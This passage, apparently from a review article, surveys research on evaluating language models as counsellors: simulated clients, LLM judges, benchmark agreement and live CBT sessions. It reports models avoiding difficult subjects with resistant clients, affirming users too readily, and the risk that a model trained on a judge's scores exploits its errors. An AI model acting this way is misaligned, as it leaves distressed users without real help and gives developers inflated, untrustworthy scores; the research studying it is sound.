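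The models differed greatly in how much they asked. Claude asked nearly four questions for every reflection (a reflection-to-question ratio of 0.27), while GPT-4.1 reflected more than it asked (1.79). Mistral asked no questions in five of its seven conversations. These ratios are rough because the judge gave each turn only one code, whereas MITI codes each utterance separately. The models ran with a minimal default prompt and were not told to act as counsellors, so the results describe ordinary assistants talking to someone in distress.

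Fonseca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the models in how much the simulated clients' mood or stress improved, though with only seven clients they could easily have missed a real difference. Even in this small sample, the models differed clearly on a scale of crisis-intervention skill, with scores ranging from 19.6 out of 36 for Mistral to 31.1 for Claude. A benchmark that scored only mood would not have shown this difference.

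Baldo and colleagues, who work at Sword Health, the company that made MindEval, tested newer models and found the opposite of what Chiu and colleagues had found. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2 each read human sessions of CBT and related therapies up to a given point and wrote the therapist's next turn. All three asked more questions than the human therapists had. They often kept asking about a topic after the client had said enough to move on, where the human therapist had moved on to something practical. They seldom explained anything about the client's problem or taught a skill.

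The models then led 40 sessions with simulated clients. Without a human therapist's turns to follow, GPT-5.6 Terra asked far fewer questions and reflected about three times as often. Skill-building almost disappeared. In the human sessions, the models had continued breathing exercises and similar practices that the therapist had begun, but they did not begin any themselves. Baldo and colleagues partly changed this balance by giving the models the ten moves as tools to choose from before each reply. All three models then asked fewer questions but still taught few skills.

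Newer models therefore probably ask more questions than those of 2024, but the evidence isn't a direct comparison, because Chiu and colleagues used motivational interviewing, Baldo and colleagues used CBT, and their prompts differed. The client matters too. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026), the simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than people playing clients, and the human counsellors used more factual reflection with them and guided the conversation less. A model might likewise ask fewer questions because its simulated client has already volunteered the information.

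A higher count also doesn't mean better exploration. A counsellor may learn less from three more questions about the missed alarm than from one about what it meant. *MIThinker* (2026) uses a more sensible standard and compares systems with good human sessions. Its counselling system asked a smaller share of open questions than some rival systems, but its share was closer to that of skilled counsellors. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) reports that a model built for motivational interviewing about diet used open questions and reflections about as often as human counsellors. Variety also matters. In *HEART* (2026), which codes 15 support strategies, models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement, while human supporters used a more even mix.

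### A client who resists for a reason

All these counts come from clients who mostly go along with the conversation. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clients Stop Following* that simulated clients often resist for only a few turns and then adopt the counsellor's view, which looks like progress. They call this "counselor-following". Their simulator, CARS, is meant to give the client a reason to resist and keep resisting.

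CARS starts with a belief diagram like those in MindVoyager and adds a second, which describes what the client believes about parts of therapy such as setting an agenda, doing homework or trusting the therapist. The man who missed work, for example, might believe that he will fail at any homework too.

After each message from the counsellor, the client model identifies the topic and checks whether it touches one of these beliefs. If it doesn't, the client cooperates. If it does, the model checks whether the counsellor's approach confirms what the client expects. For example, if the counsellor assigns a sleep diary and says it only takes discipline, this confirms the client's expectation that he is about to fail again, so he becomes defensive or evasive. If the counsellor instead asks what he thinks might go wrong, the belief may not determine his answer, which then depends more on his mood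 and the style of counselling he likes. The model also updates a mood value from 0 to 100, and a very low value makes the client end the conversation.

Four CBT experts rated transcripts of sessions with this simulator. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the client, as in the main experiment, they gave 3.87 out of 5 for whether the resistance was of the intended type and 3.96 for whether it appeared at a plausible moment. These scores are decent, but the experts did not counsel the client themselves.

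### Nineteen counsellors and two kinds of client

Qin and colleagues tested 19 AI counsellors on the same 30 client profiles. Four were general-purpose models, 11 were systems trained for counselling, including CAMEL, and four were versions of their own system, STREAMS. In STREAMS, one model picks a strategy, such as clarification or confrontation, and another writes a reply that uses it. They tested each counsellor with resistant clients from CARS and cooperative clients from an older simulator. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the sessions with the measures from *PsychEval*, the multi-session benchmark.

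The table gives results for six of the counsellors. STREAMS-RL and STREAMS-RG both use a model trained by reinforcement learning to choose strategies, but GPT-5.4 writes the replies in STREAMS-RG. The CTRS scores appear to be out of 10, and a higher PANAS score means better mood.

| Counsellor | CTRS, cooperative | CTRS, resistant | PANAS, cooperative | PANAS, resistant | Share of client turns showing resistance (CARS) |
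|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.52 | 9.33 | 2.57 | 2.79 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 7.62 | 8.60 | 2.89 | 3.02 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.13 | 8.33 | 2.55 | 3.16 | 0.43 |
| CAMEL | 6.20 | 4.70 | 2.88 | 3.03 | 0.43 |
| STREAMS-RL | 9.28 | 7.87 | 2.83 | 3.25 | 0.23 |
| STREAMS-RG | 9.75 | 8.94 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 0.19 |

General-purpose models scored highest on most measures with resistant clients, and GPT-5.4 led on the CTRS. Surprisingly, all four general-purpose models also scored higher on the CTRS with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. Most of the specialised systems scored lower with resistant clients.

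To explain this, Qin and colleagues looked at how the counsellors behaved. With resistant clients, the general-purpose models educated the client or asked about the client's thoughts and feelings, and seldom addressed the resistance directly. Their clients stayed cooperative in more than 70% of turns. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models were avoiding difficult subjects, that the judge gave them higher scores for it, and that the clients' mood scores rose because painful material came up less often.

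Avoidance is a reasonable explanation for some of the CTRS result, but mood scores were higher with resistant clients for 16 of the 19 counsellors, not just the general-purpose models. The average difference was 0.37 for the general-purpose models and 0.59 for the four versions of STREAMS, which were supposed to be facing the resistance. If a higher mood score is a sign of avoidance, STREAMS avoided more than the general-purpose models did. The two simulators may instead produce clients whose moods the judge rates differently.

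Qin and colleagues provide better evidence by counting the specific people, places, symptoms and events that the counsellor mentions. Two collections of real counselling averaged about 15 and 16 per session, while the synthetic CACTUS sessions averaged 4.5. In one real session, a mother was afraid to leave her three-year-old son with his therapist, and the counsellor kept returning to what might happen in that room, such as the boy falling off the table or a stranger taking him. With resistant clients, STREAMS scored higher on this count than the general-purpose models, which suggests that it stayed closer to the clients' problems. However, the count gives trivial details the same weight as important ones.

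### A score for answering the unexpected

Qin and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't depend on a judge's taste. They began with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the client's turn helps to predict the counsellor's reply. If the counsellor gives the same reassurance whatever the client says, it is zero. Their version, the entropy-weighted time-step mutual information (EWTS-MI), gives more weight to turns in which the client does something unexpected:

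EWTS-MI = Σ *w*ₜ · pmi(*p*ₜ; *c*ₜ₊₁) / Σ *w*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = −log₂ *p*(*p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the client's turn and *c*ₜ₊₁ is the counsellor's reply. The pointwise mutual information, pmi, measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. The weight *w*ₜ is larger when the client's turn is less probable.

Suppose a session has two client turns. The first is a polite agreement with a probability of 1/2, so its weight is 1 bit. The second is a sudden refusal to do homework with a probability of 1/16, so its weight is 4 bits. If the pointwise information is 0.2 for the first reply and 1.0 for the second, the EWTS-MI is (1 × 0.2 + 4 × 1.0) / 5 = 0.84, while the unweighted average is 0.6. If the counsellor instead responded closely to the agreement and hardly at all to the refusal, so that the two values were swapped, the unweighted average would still be 0.6 but the EWTS-MI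 would be only 0.36.

GPT-5.4 scored 1.15 with resistant clients, the highest of all 19 counsellors. It had scored 0.47 with cooperative clients, so it apparently became more responsive when clients resisted. STREAMS-RL's score fell from 1.30 with cooperative clients to 0.79 with resistant ones. Qin and colleagues still discount GPT-5.4's result because, they argue, it used its responsiveness to defuse resistance without working on it.

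Qin and colleagues may be right that the score doesn't measure skill. A counsellor who apologised and changed the subject whenever a client objected could score well, because their responses would be highly predictable from the client's behaviour. But the same doubt applies to every counsellor in the study, including STREAMS. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that the probabilities can be unstable in short conversations.

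### Avoidance or tact

DeepSeek-V3.2 played the clients, judged the sessions and was one of the counsellors. It didn't obviously favour itself, since it gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini higher CTRS scores. The larger problem is that any peculiarity in how DeepSeek interprets resistance could affect both the client's behaviour and the scores. The comparison between the two kinds of client is also weakened by how the sessions were cut. A language model ended each finished conversation at the point it identified as the natural end, but it had different instructions for resistant sessions, such as stopping when the client accepted a suggestion or began repeating themselves.

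Qin and colleagues were also promoting their own system, STREAMS, which had some advantages. Its training rewarded it for improving a simulated client's mood and for moving through the planned stages of a session. They say it also receives the client's current mood value from CARS, which no ordinary counsellor would have.

The four CBT practitioners didn't rate any of the general-purpose models on its own, so their ratings can't settle whether those models were avoiding resistance. They rated the four versions of STREAMS and two specialised systems, and gave STREAMS-RG the highest marks for strategy, staying on the core issue and making progress. Qin and colleagues say these ratings contradict the LLM judge's scores. Yet the judge also gave STREAMS-RG the highest CTRS score of those six systems.

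The amount of resistance is also hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues call GPT-5.4's rate of 0.26 low and treat it as a sign of avoidance, but they call STREAMS-RL's rate of 0.23 moderate. Under the rules of CARS, a client resists less when the counsellor stops confirming his fears, which is what good counselling should achieve, but also when the counsellor never raises the subject. Telling which happened requires reading the conversation.

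In motivational interviewing, arguing with a resistant client is a mistake. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) follows MITI in counting both persuasion and confrontation against the counsellor, but CARE-Bench marked models down for avoiding confrontation. "Confrontation" may not refer to quite the same behaviour in each scheme, and the psychologists in Baldo and colleagues' study had trouble agreeing on what counts as a challenge.

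The general-purpose models also turn to education, which is harder to defend. Explaining how anxiety works to someone who has just refused an exercise can be another form of the righting reflex, and Chiu and colleagues found more education in low-quality human sessions than in high-quality ones. The models' questions about thoughts and feelings are easier to defend, since Qin and colleagues themselves recommend open questions for reaching a resistant client's core beliefs. Yet they treat such questions as a safe retreat when general-purpose models ask them and as part of a balanced approach when STREAMS does.

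In the session chosen to show STREAMS at its best, the counsellor also gives way. The client, who works in a laboratory, objects to rating a problem with a number because it feels like being assessed at work. The counsellor acknowledges the objection, drops the rating and asks what has been happening lately. The client then describes staring at an unfinished conclusion after a colleague published yet another paper.

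## How far simulated clients and automated judges can be trusted

Tests such as MindEval, CARE-Bench and MindVoyager depend on a simulated client and an LLM judge, and either can distort the result. Several research groups have compared both with people in the same roles.

### Simulated patients who recover too soon

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with people in conversations about depression. The study ran seven language models in two simulators: Patient-Ψ, which gives the model a CBT belief diagram, and Roleplay-doh, which turns experts' feedback into rules for the model. Each simulated patient had a profile based on one of the human conversations and talked to an LLM counsellor for up to 16 turns. Another language model then labelled every patient message as positive, negative or neutral, and assigned it to a stage of therapy. Patients repeat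 a story they are stuck in during the "problem" stage, start to reflect on it in "transition", and see or feel something differently in "change".

The people wrote an average of 18 words per message, while the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the model and simulator. Over 40% of the people stayed in the problem stage throughout the 16 turns, but most simulated patients had left it by about turn 3. The simulated patients' messages started out negative and rapidly became more positive by the fourth turn. The people's moods were more mixed, and 30% to 50% of them wrote something neutral at any given turn, which simulated patients seldom did. Simulated patients played by the same model also resembled one another, with very little difference in their range of vocabulary, whereas the people's range varied widely.

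When simulated clients write long messages, exploring their problems looks easier than it is. A client who writes 200 words about missing work may well mention drinking and rehab before anyone asks. The counsellor then has plenty to reflect back, and a judge may credit it for understanding that took no skill. This is probably the easiest fault to fix. In TherapyGym, Huang and colleagues tell the patient model to write no more than three sentences.

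When simulated clients recover quickly, their mood scores rise whatever the counsellor does. Ψ-Arena's client, for example, is told to improve. A judge may also credit the counsellor's questions for insight that the client would have shown anyway. Simulated clients also vary little, so a routine that works on one will probably work on most of them, and a hundred sessions provide less evidence than sessions with a hundred different people would.

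Easy simulated clients need not change the ranking, since every counsellor gets the same ones. But they push scores towards the top of the scale, and they probably help passive counsellors more than skilled ones, who could have got a reticent client to open up. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier findings that overly cooperative simulated users can inflate a system's scores, but they did not themselves measure the effect on counsellors' scores.

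A stronger model does not necessarily make a better simulated client. Patient-Ψ with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, matched the human conversations most closely, scoring 61.8 out of 100. Roleplay-doh with the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored lowest, at 33.3. Patient-Ψ did better than Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models, and the two were nearly tied with the seventh. Hoang and colleagues suspect that larger models are too coherent and self-aware to sound like patients.

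Twenty mental health professionals read pairs of simulated conversations and chose the more realistic one in each. The majority choice matched PSI-Bench's ranking about 92% of the time. The two simulators in a pair were always at least four places apart, so this is little evidence that the ranking is right for simulators with similar scores. A larger limitation is that the human conversations were acted or crowdsourced. Someone paid to chat about depression may write less than a patient who wants help, so the true gap in length between simulated and real patients could be smaller. Still, the professionals' comments support the general finding. They described the less realistic patients as polished, unusually articulate, and too quick to propose their own solutions.

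### Clients who need a reason to trust

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives each piece of information its own trust threshold to slow the client's disclosures. Trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. After each exchange, it rises or falls by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on how the counsellor behaved and what the client is like. The client might talk about sleeping badly from the start but keep a childhood rejection to himself until he trusts the counsellor more. If the counsellor asks about it too early, he may object, go quiet or change the subject. MindVoyager, by contrast, makes all the client's beliefs available after a single good question.

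Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with three other simulators in 160 sessions of 15 turns, with GPT-4o playing every client. People with a background in psychology rated 80 of the sessions without knowing which simulator had produced them. GPT-5.4 rated all 160 using the same guidelines. The table also includes a version of PatientAct without the step that determines the client's feelings and behaviour before each reply. All scores are out of 5.

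| Simulator | Resistance: people | Resistance: GPT-5.4 | Pace of disclosure: people | Pace of disclosure: GPT-5.4 | Realism: people | Realism: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 3.82 | 3.25 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.85 |
| PatientAct without the reaction step | 2.98 | 3.45 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.55 | 3.92 |
| Patient-Ψ | 3.02 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.60 | 3.52 | 3.60 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.50 | 4.05 | 3.37 | 3.23 |
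| ConsistentMI | 3.15 | 3.83 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 2.83 | 3.17 |

People rated the full version of PatientAct highest on all five measures in the study. GPT-5.4 preferred ConsistentMI's resistance and Patient-Ψ's pace of disclosure, and it rated PatientAct without the reaction step above the full version on all five measures. A developer relying on GPT-5.4 would have removed a step that made the client more convincing to people. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, but GPT-5.4's scores correlated even more weakly with theirs, at 0.09 to 0.37. Sabour and colleagues say that compliant clients inflate evaluations of LLM therapists, but they did not test whether any counsellor scores lower with PatientAct.

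### Comparisons with real users

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle conversations that may involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. To check the simulated patients, Vowels and colleagues compared their wording with 50 voice conversations between real users and an AI system called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But they compared chunks of about 20 words, which can't show whether a message is too long or a patient cheers up too soon. None of the real users was at risk, whereas 160 of K-Bench's 200 cases involve some risk.

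Huang and colleagues used a simpler check for TherapyGym, in which an annotator read 40 simulated conversations and correctly matched each to one of ten patient profiles. The patient model evidently keeps to its profile. But a real client might not reveal enough in a short session for a stranger to make that match, so the perfect score could also mean that the simulated patients are too open, a fault that Kim and colleagues' experts noticed in simulated clients.

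Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI models, has made the most ambitious attempt to base simulated users on real ones. In August 2026 it published a test of how 77 model variants respond to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health, which it used to make its 157 simulated users more realistic. It also checked the simulated users and the automated judges with human labels, automated diagnostics and data from real traffic.

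Transluce has released a dataset describing this real use, which should help designers of counselling benchmarks because people may write to a chatbot quite differently from how they talk to a therapist. But usage data can't show what people left out. Transluce also designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases rather than typical ones, and the 14 behaviours it scores concern crises more than counselling skill.

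### Ranking correctly but scoring too high

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, distinguish consistency, agreement and bias when comparing an LLM judge's scores with those of experts. A judge is consistent with experts if it ranks the counsellors in the same order, with similar gaps between their scores. It agrees with them if it also gives the same scores. Bias is the average difference between its scores and theirs. In this invented example, experts and two judges score four counsellors from 1 to 5.

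| | Experts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Counsellor 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Counsellor 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Counsellor 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| **Average** | **2.75** | **3.75** | **2.75** |
| **Bias** | | **+1.0** | **0** |

Judge A scores every counsellor one point too high but ranks them in the correct order. Judge B has no bias on average, yet it ranks the two worst counsellors highest. If the pass mark were 4, Judge A would pass two counsellors whom the experts would fail. Judge A would still be more useful, because subtracting one point from each score would correct it, while shifting all of Judge B's scores would leave its ranking wrong.

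Badawi and colleagues measure consistency and agreement with intraclass correlations, which separate the variation between counsellors (MSR) from the variation between raters (MSC) and whatever is left over (MSE). With *n* counsellors and *k* raters:

Consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (*k* − 1) · MSE)

Agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (*k* − 1) · MSE + *k* · (MSC − MSE) / *n*)

For Judge A and the experts, *n* is 4, *k* is 2, MSR is 0.83, MSC is 2 and MSE is 0. Consistency is therefore 0.83 / 0.83 = 1, but agreement is only 0.83 / (0.83 + 2 × 2 / 4) = 0.45.

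### Four judges and 1,000 conversations

Badawi and colleagues built MentalBench-100k from 10,000 single exchanges in counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine written by language models. They used 1,000 of these exchanges for MentalAlign-70k. Three experts with psychiatric training shared the work of scoring their 10,000 replies on seven qualities, which produced 70,000 ratings. Four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then scored the same replies. The table gives the range across the judges.

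| Quality | Type | Consistency | Agreement | Bias (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Cognitive | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | Cognitive | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | Cognitive | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | Cognitive | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | Affective | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
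| Helpfulness | Affective | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | Affective | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

The judges did best on guidance and informativeness. On empathy, much like Judge A, their rankings were similar to the experts' but their scores were well over half a point too high. Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges are more reliable on cognitive qualities than on affective ones. That is true of guidance and informativeness, but relevance and safety, which they also class as cognitive, had some of the worst results in the study.

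Consistency on safety may be low because the models differed too little for a judge to tell them apart. The experts gave each of the nine models an average safety score of at least 4.46 out of 5. But CounselBench's judges also missed harmful sentences that experts had flagged, so it would be unwise to assume that these judges are more reliable than their low consistency suggests.

Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating consistency, so a high value shows that a judge can rank models but not that it can tell which of two replies is more empathetic. On individual replies, the judges' empathy scores were typically off by about a point. The estimates are also uncertain because there were only nine models to rank. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's consistency on empathy runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

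### Stable scores that experts do not share

Newer judges still give generous scores. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 as judges of 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Each model scored every session three times. Fifteen counselling experts also rated the sessions, and each session received 8 to 10 expert ratings. There were five scales, each running from 1 to 5, and four of them came from motivational interviewing.

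All four judges rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 points (Claude Opus 4.8) to 1.93 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Repeating the scoring would not have revealed this gap. The judges' scores for partnership, which is how far the counsellor works with the client as an equal, varied very little between runs (reliabilities of 0.90 to 0.95). Yet GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated partnership much higher than the experts did in some conditions.

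The judges' overall scores had a more serious problem than being too high. GPT-4 Turbo played the counsellor in 12 of the sessions, half with a minimal prompt and half with a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question. The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions.

| Average score (1–5) | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
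| Overall, minimal prompt | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| Overall, structured prompt | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Partnership, minimal prompt | 2.09 | 2.61 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| Partnership, structured prompt | 3.20 | 4.00 | 4.42 | 3.19 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored the minimal sessions about half a point higher overall than the structured ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely distinguished the two. On partnership, all four judges scored the structured sessions higher, as the experts did. Overall quality scores therefore seem riskier to rely on than scores for something specific, at least with these prompts. One possible reason is that the judges, in their written explanations, often gave credit for a respectful tone, an orderly conversation and quick progress to a plan, while the experts complained about directiveness and shallow reflection of feelings.

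Simulated clients made the judges' task harder. One scale measured how well the counsellor softened "sustain talk", the client's arguments against changing. The experts rated the clients 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness and found them compliant and formal, with little resistance. This left little sustain talk to soften, yet all four judges gave average scores above 4 on this scale. The experts hardly agreed with each other on it, and the reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.03, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 on the other four scales. Averaging the experts' ratings makes them much more reliable on those four, but the experts had no joint training in using the scales, and 18 sessions about problems at work are a small sample.

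### Agreeing with a consensus

K-Bench reports much better results for its judge, GPT-4o. Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts on a detailed rubric. At least three rated each transcript, and Vowels and colleagues combined their answers into a consensus. GPT-4o matched the consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues say the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians.

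That comparison favours the judge, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's answers. Suppose each clinician independently gave the right answer to a yes-or-no item 94.4% of the time. Two clinicians would both be right or both be wrong, and therefore agree, 89.4% of the time (0.944² + 0.056²). But one clinician would match a correct consensus 94.4% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did. This rough calculation suggests that the judge is about as good as one clinician, which is still respectable for a judge that can read thousands of transcripts.

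Some of the agreement also comes from easy items. The judge matched the consensus on every item about clinical judgement and supportive conversation, where models seldom lose marks, but on 87.0% of items about exploring risk, such as whether the counsellor asked about contributing and protective factors. Vowels and colleagues say they used the 151 transcripts for both calibration and validation. If they adjusted the judge on those transcripts, it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

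The 125 model configurations in K-Bench differed most in risk exploration, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 out of 100. Their scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8, and their scores for supportive conversation were consistently high. A model can therefore sound supportive throughout and still fail to ask what it needs to know. However, risk, like symptoms, is easier to test for than a core belief.

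### The same replies on three benchmarks

Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the same replies in a similar order. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested this by scoring replies from CounselBench, MentalBench-100k and MentalChat16K with each benchmark's own metrics and judges.

The three methods mostly agreed on the overall rankings. They put CounselBench's four sources of replies in the same order, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first and the human therapists last. For the nine models in MentalBench, the rank correlations between methods were 0.87 to 0.93. The same three models always ranked lowest, but GPT-4o came first by CounselBench's method and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first by the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 came second by one method and fourth by the others. The benchmarks can therefore separate good models from poor ones, but which model ranks first can depend on the benchmark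 used.

The three benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order on empathy, the only quality they all score. Sprigler and colleagues found that the rankings differed more on related qualities that the benchmarks define differently. One version of Mixtral, for example, came fifth for specificity on CounselBench, second for relevance on MentalBench and third for active listening on MentalChat16K. Even complete agreement would not show that the benchmarks measure counselling competence, because all three use LLM judges to grade single replies, and those judges could easily share a bias towards long, warm answers.

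Scores are much less stable than rankings. When Sprigler and colleagues replaced MentalChat16K's discontinued judges with newer models, the scores for the same replies fell, especially for empathy and active listening. On their own unified rubric, one small DeepSeek model averaged 3.92 out of 10 for overall quality with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and 7.71 with Llama 3.3. An LLM counsellor's score can therefore rise or fall just because someone changed the judge. K-Bench avoids this by keeping the same version of GPT-4o as its judge.

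### Training a counsellor on its score

A judge's errors matter more when developers train a model on its scores, because the model can learn to exploit them. Huang and colleagues therefore built TherapyJudgeBench before training anything. It consists of 116 short CBT sessions between LLM counsellors and simulated patients, with 993 ratings by two licensed practitioners. On the CTRS, the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners. The two practitioners' correlation with each other averaged 0.58 on the 23 sessions they both rated.

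They agreed least on two items, the application of CBT techniques and guided discovery, and Huang and colleagues left both out of the reward. Guided discovery is the item closest to exploration. The reward for a session uses the other nine:

*R* = Σ (CTRS score / 6) − 0.1 × (number of safety failures)

Not addressing a crisis is one of four possible safety failures. As written, the formula seems too lenient, since ignoring a crisis subtracts 0.1 and one extra point on homework adds 0.17. But Huang and colleagues elsewhere call the reward a weighted average. If they averaged the nine scores instead of adding them, ignoring a crisis would lower the reward as much as losing five points on a single item.

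They used this reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model held four sessions with each simulated patient, and the training adjusted it towards the sessions that scored best. The judge's average score for the model rose from 0.16 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect CTRS score. The two practitioners, who weren't told which version they were reading, also rated the trained model much higher, at 0.57 against 0.15 for the untrained one. A score of 0.57 is about 3.4 out of 6 per item, slightly below the 3.6 average a therapist needs to reach the usual threshold of 40.

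Both practitioners were coauthors, and they may have recognised the trained model because it tended to set agendas and ask for feedback. But a clinician from outside the project also preferred it, with scores of 0.69 against 0.19 on ten sessions of each version. Two LLM judges that were not used in the training also rated it higher. When Huang and colleagues added CBT jargon to old sessions, the judge's score did not rise. The improvement therefore seems real, at least as the CTRS measures it.

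It is hard to tell how much of the trained model's gain is new skill, because better instructions alone produced about two-thirds of it. The original model's instructions were only to be a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise. When Huang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt, without training the model, its score on all 11 items rose from 0.20 to 0.47. The trained version scored 0.61.

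Huang and colleagues also had the judge score 133 sessions by human counsellors. The good sessions averaged 0.41 and the poor ones 0.13, which is useful evidence that the judge can recognise bad counselling. But oddly, it scored a small model trained for a few hours well above the good human counsellors. This is partly because the human sessions came from motivational interviewing, which does not call for a CBT agenda or homework. That difference explains less of the gap on interpersonal effectiveness, where the trained model scored 0.78 and the good human counsellors 0.69.

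The trained model also improved on guided discovery, which the reward did not include. Its score on that item rose from below 0.1 to above 0.7 with two simulators that Huang and colleagues had not used in training. Only the LLM judge rated guided discovery in the trained model's sessions; the practitioners and the outside clinician did not.

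## Live sessions with people, rated by clinicians

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), human raters scored a chatbot's guided discovery with real clients. The clients were 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry, perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations. Each came in for a single 30-minute CBT session and typed to the chatbot. Unlike simulated clients, the students had no prompt telling them to feel better by round 16, and they could ignore or misinterpret a question.

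As Dolan reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (2026), a second language model in the background tracked the time and the conversation. It steered the chatbot from building a connection to working out the problem, then to an intervention and a polite ending. Sessions averaged 49 messages. Trained graduate students read the transcripts and scored them on the CTRS.

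The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1 out of 66, slightly below the usual threshold of 40, and it reached the threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Arthur Herbener told Dolan that the team was surprised by how much the chatbot's skill varied. Because each student had only one session, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot was inconsistent or some students were harder to counsel.

Herbener and colleagues combined 18 earlier studies to see how human therapists score on the same scale. The therapists averaged 40.3, barely above the threshold. The chatbot did better than the therapists on general skills such as empathy, validation and collaboration, but worse on skills specific to CBT. It had trouble identifying key beliefs, guiding students towards their own insights and adapting its techniques to the person.

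Human therapists also tend to be weaker at technique than at relating to people, as Goldberg and colleagues' community therapists were, but the gap was wider for the chatbot. CARE-Bench found a similar weakness with simulated clients. The chatbot's clients here were real students, so its weakness can't be explained by a client model that had no beliefs to find.

### Which human therapists the chatbot matched

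The comparison depends heavily on which human studies it includes. Herbener and colleagues express the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A negative value means the chatbot scored lower.

| Human studies | Number | *d* | Approximate human average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the comparison | 17 | −0.296 | 40.3 |
| High quality | 6 | −0.083 | 38.7 |
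| Medium quality | 5 | +0.516 | 34.3 |
| The rest | 6 | about −1.2 (calculated) | 47 |

The calculated figures are rough. If a gap of 2.2 points (40.3 − 38.1) equals 0.296 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 7.4 points. The last row also assumes that all 17 studies have equal weight in the overall result.

The difference between the chatbot and the therapists disappeared in the comparison with the six strongest studies because therapists in those studies scored lower than therapists overall. A small difference is also harder to detect with only six studies, but a gap of about 0.6 points on a 66-point scale would hardly matter even if it were real. The chatbot's overall deficit seems to come from the other six studies, in which therapists averaged about 47. These studies were presumably weaker, and their scores may have been too high, for example if supervisors rated their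 own trainees.

But study quality can't fully explain the differences, because therapists scored lowest in the medium-quality studies, half a standard deviation below the chatbot. The studies probably also differed in how experienced the therapists were and how ill their patients were. A developer could truthfully report that this chatbot was better than human therapists, equal to them or much worse, depending on which studies they chose.

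Herbener warns that similar scores do not mean the chatbot and the therapists are equally competent or effective. The team never compared them directly, and the problems they dealt with may have differed in kind and severity. The researchers had excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder, which should have made the chatbot's work easier. But half an hour of typing leaves less time to find a belief than a longer spoken session.

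The raters also knew that they were reading a chatbot's work, so those who distrusted chatbots may have scored it too low, and those who expected little may have scored it too high. Their scale was designed for recordings, in which raters can hear the therapist's tone of voice, but they had only text. They may have mistaken polite wording for warmth, which could have inflated the chatbot's scores for general skills, where it did best. Herbener also suggests that assessments may need new measures of language models' tendency to affirm users too readily, since challenging a client's beliefs is often considered important for change.

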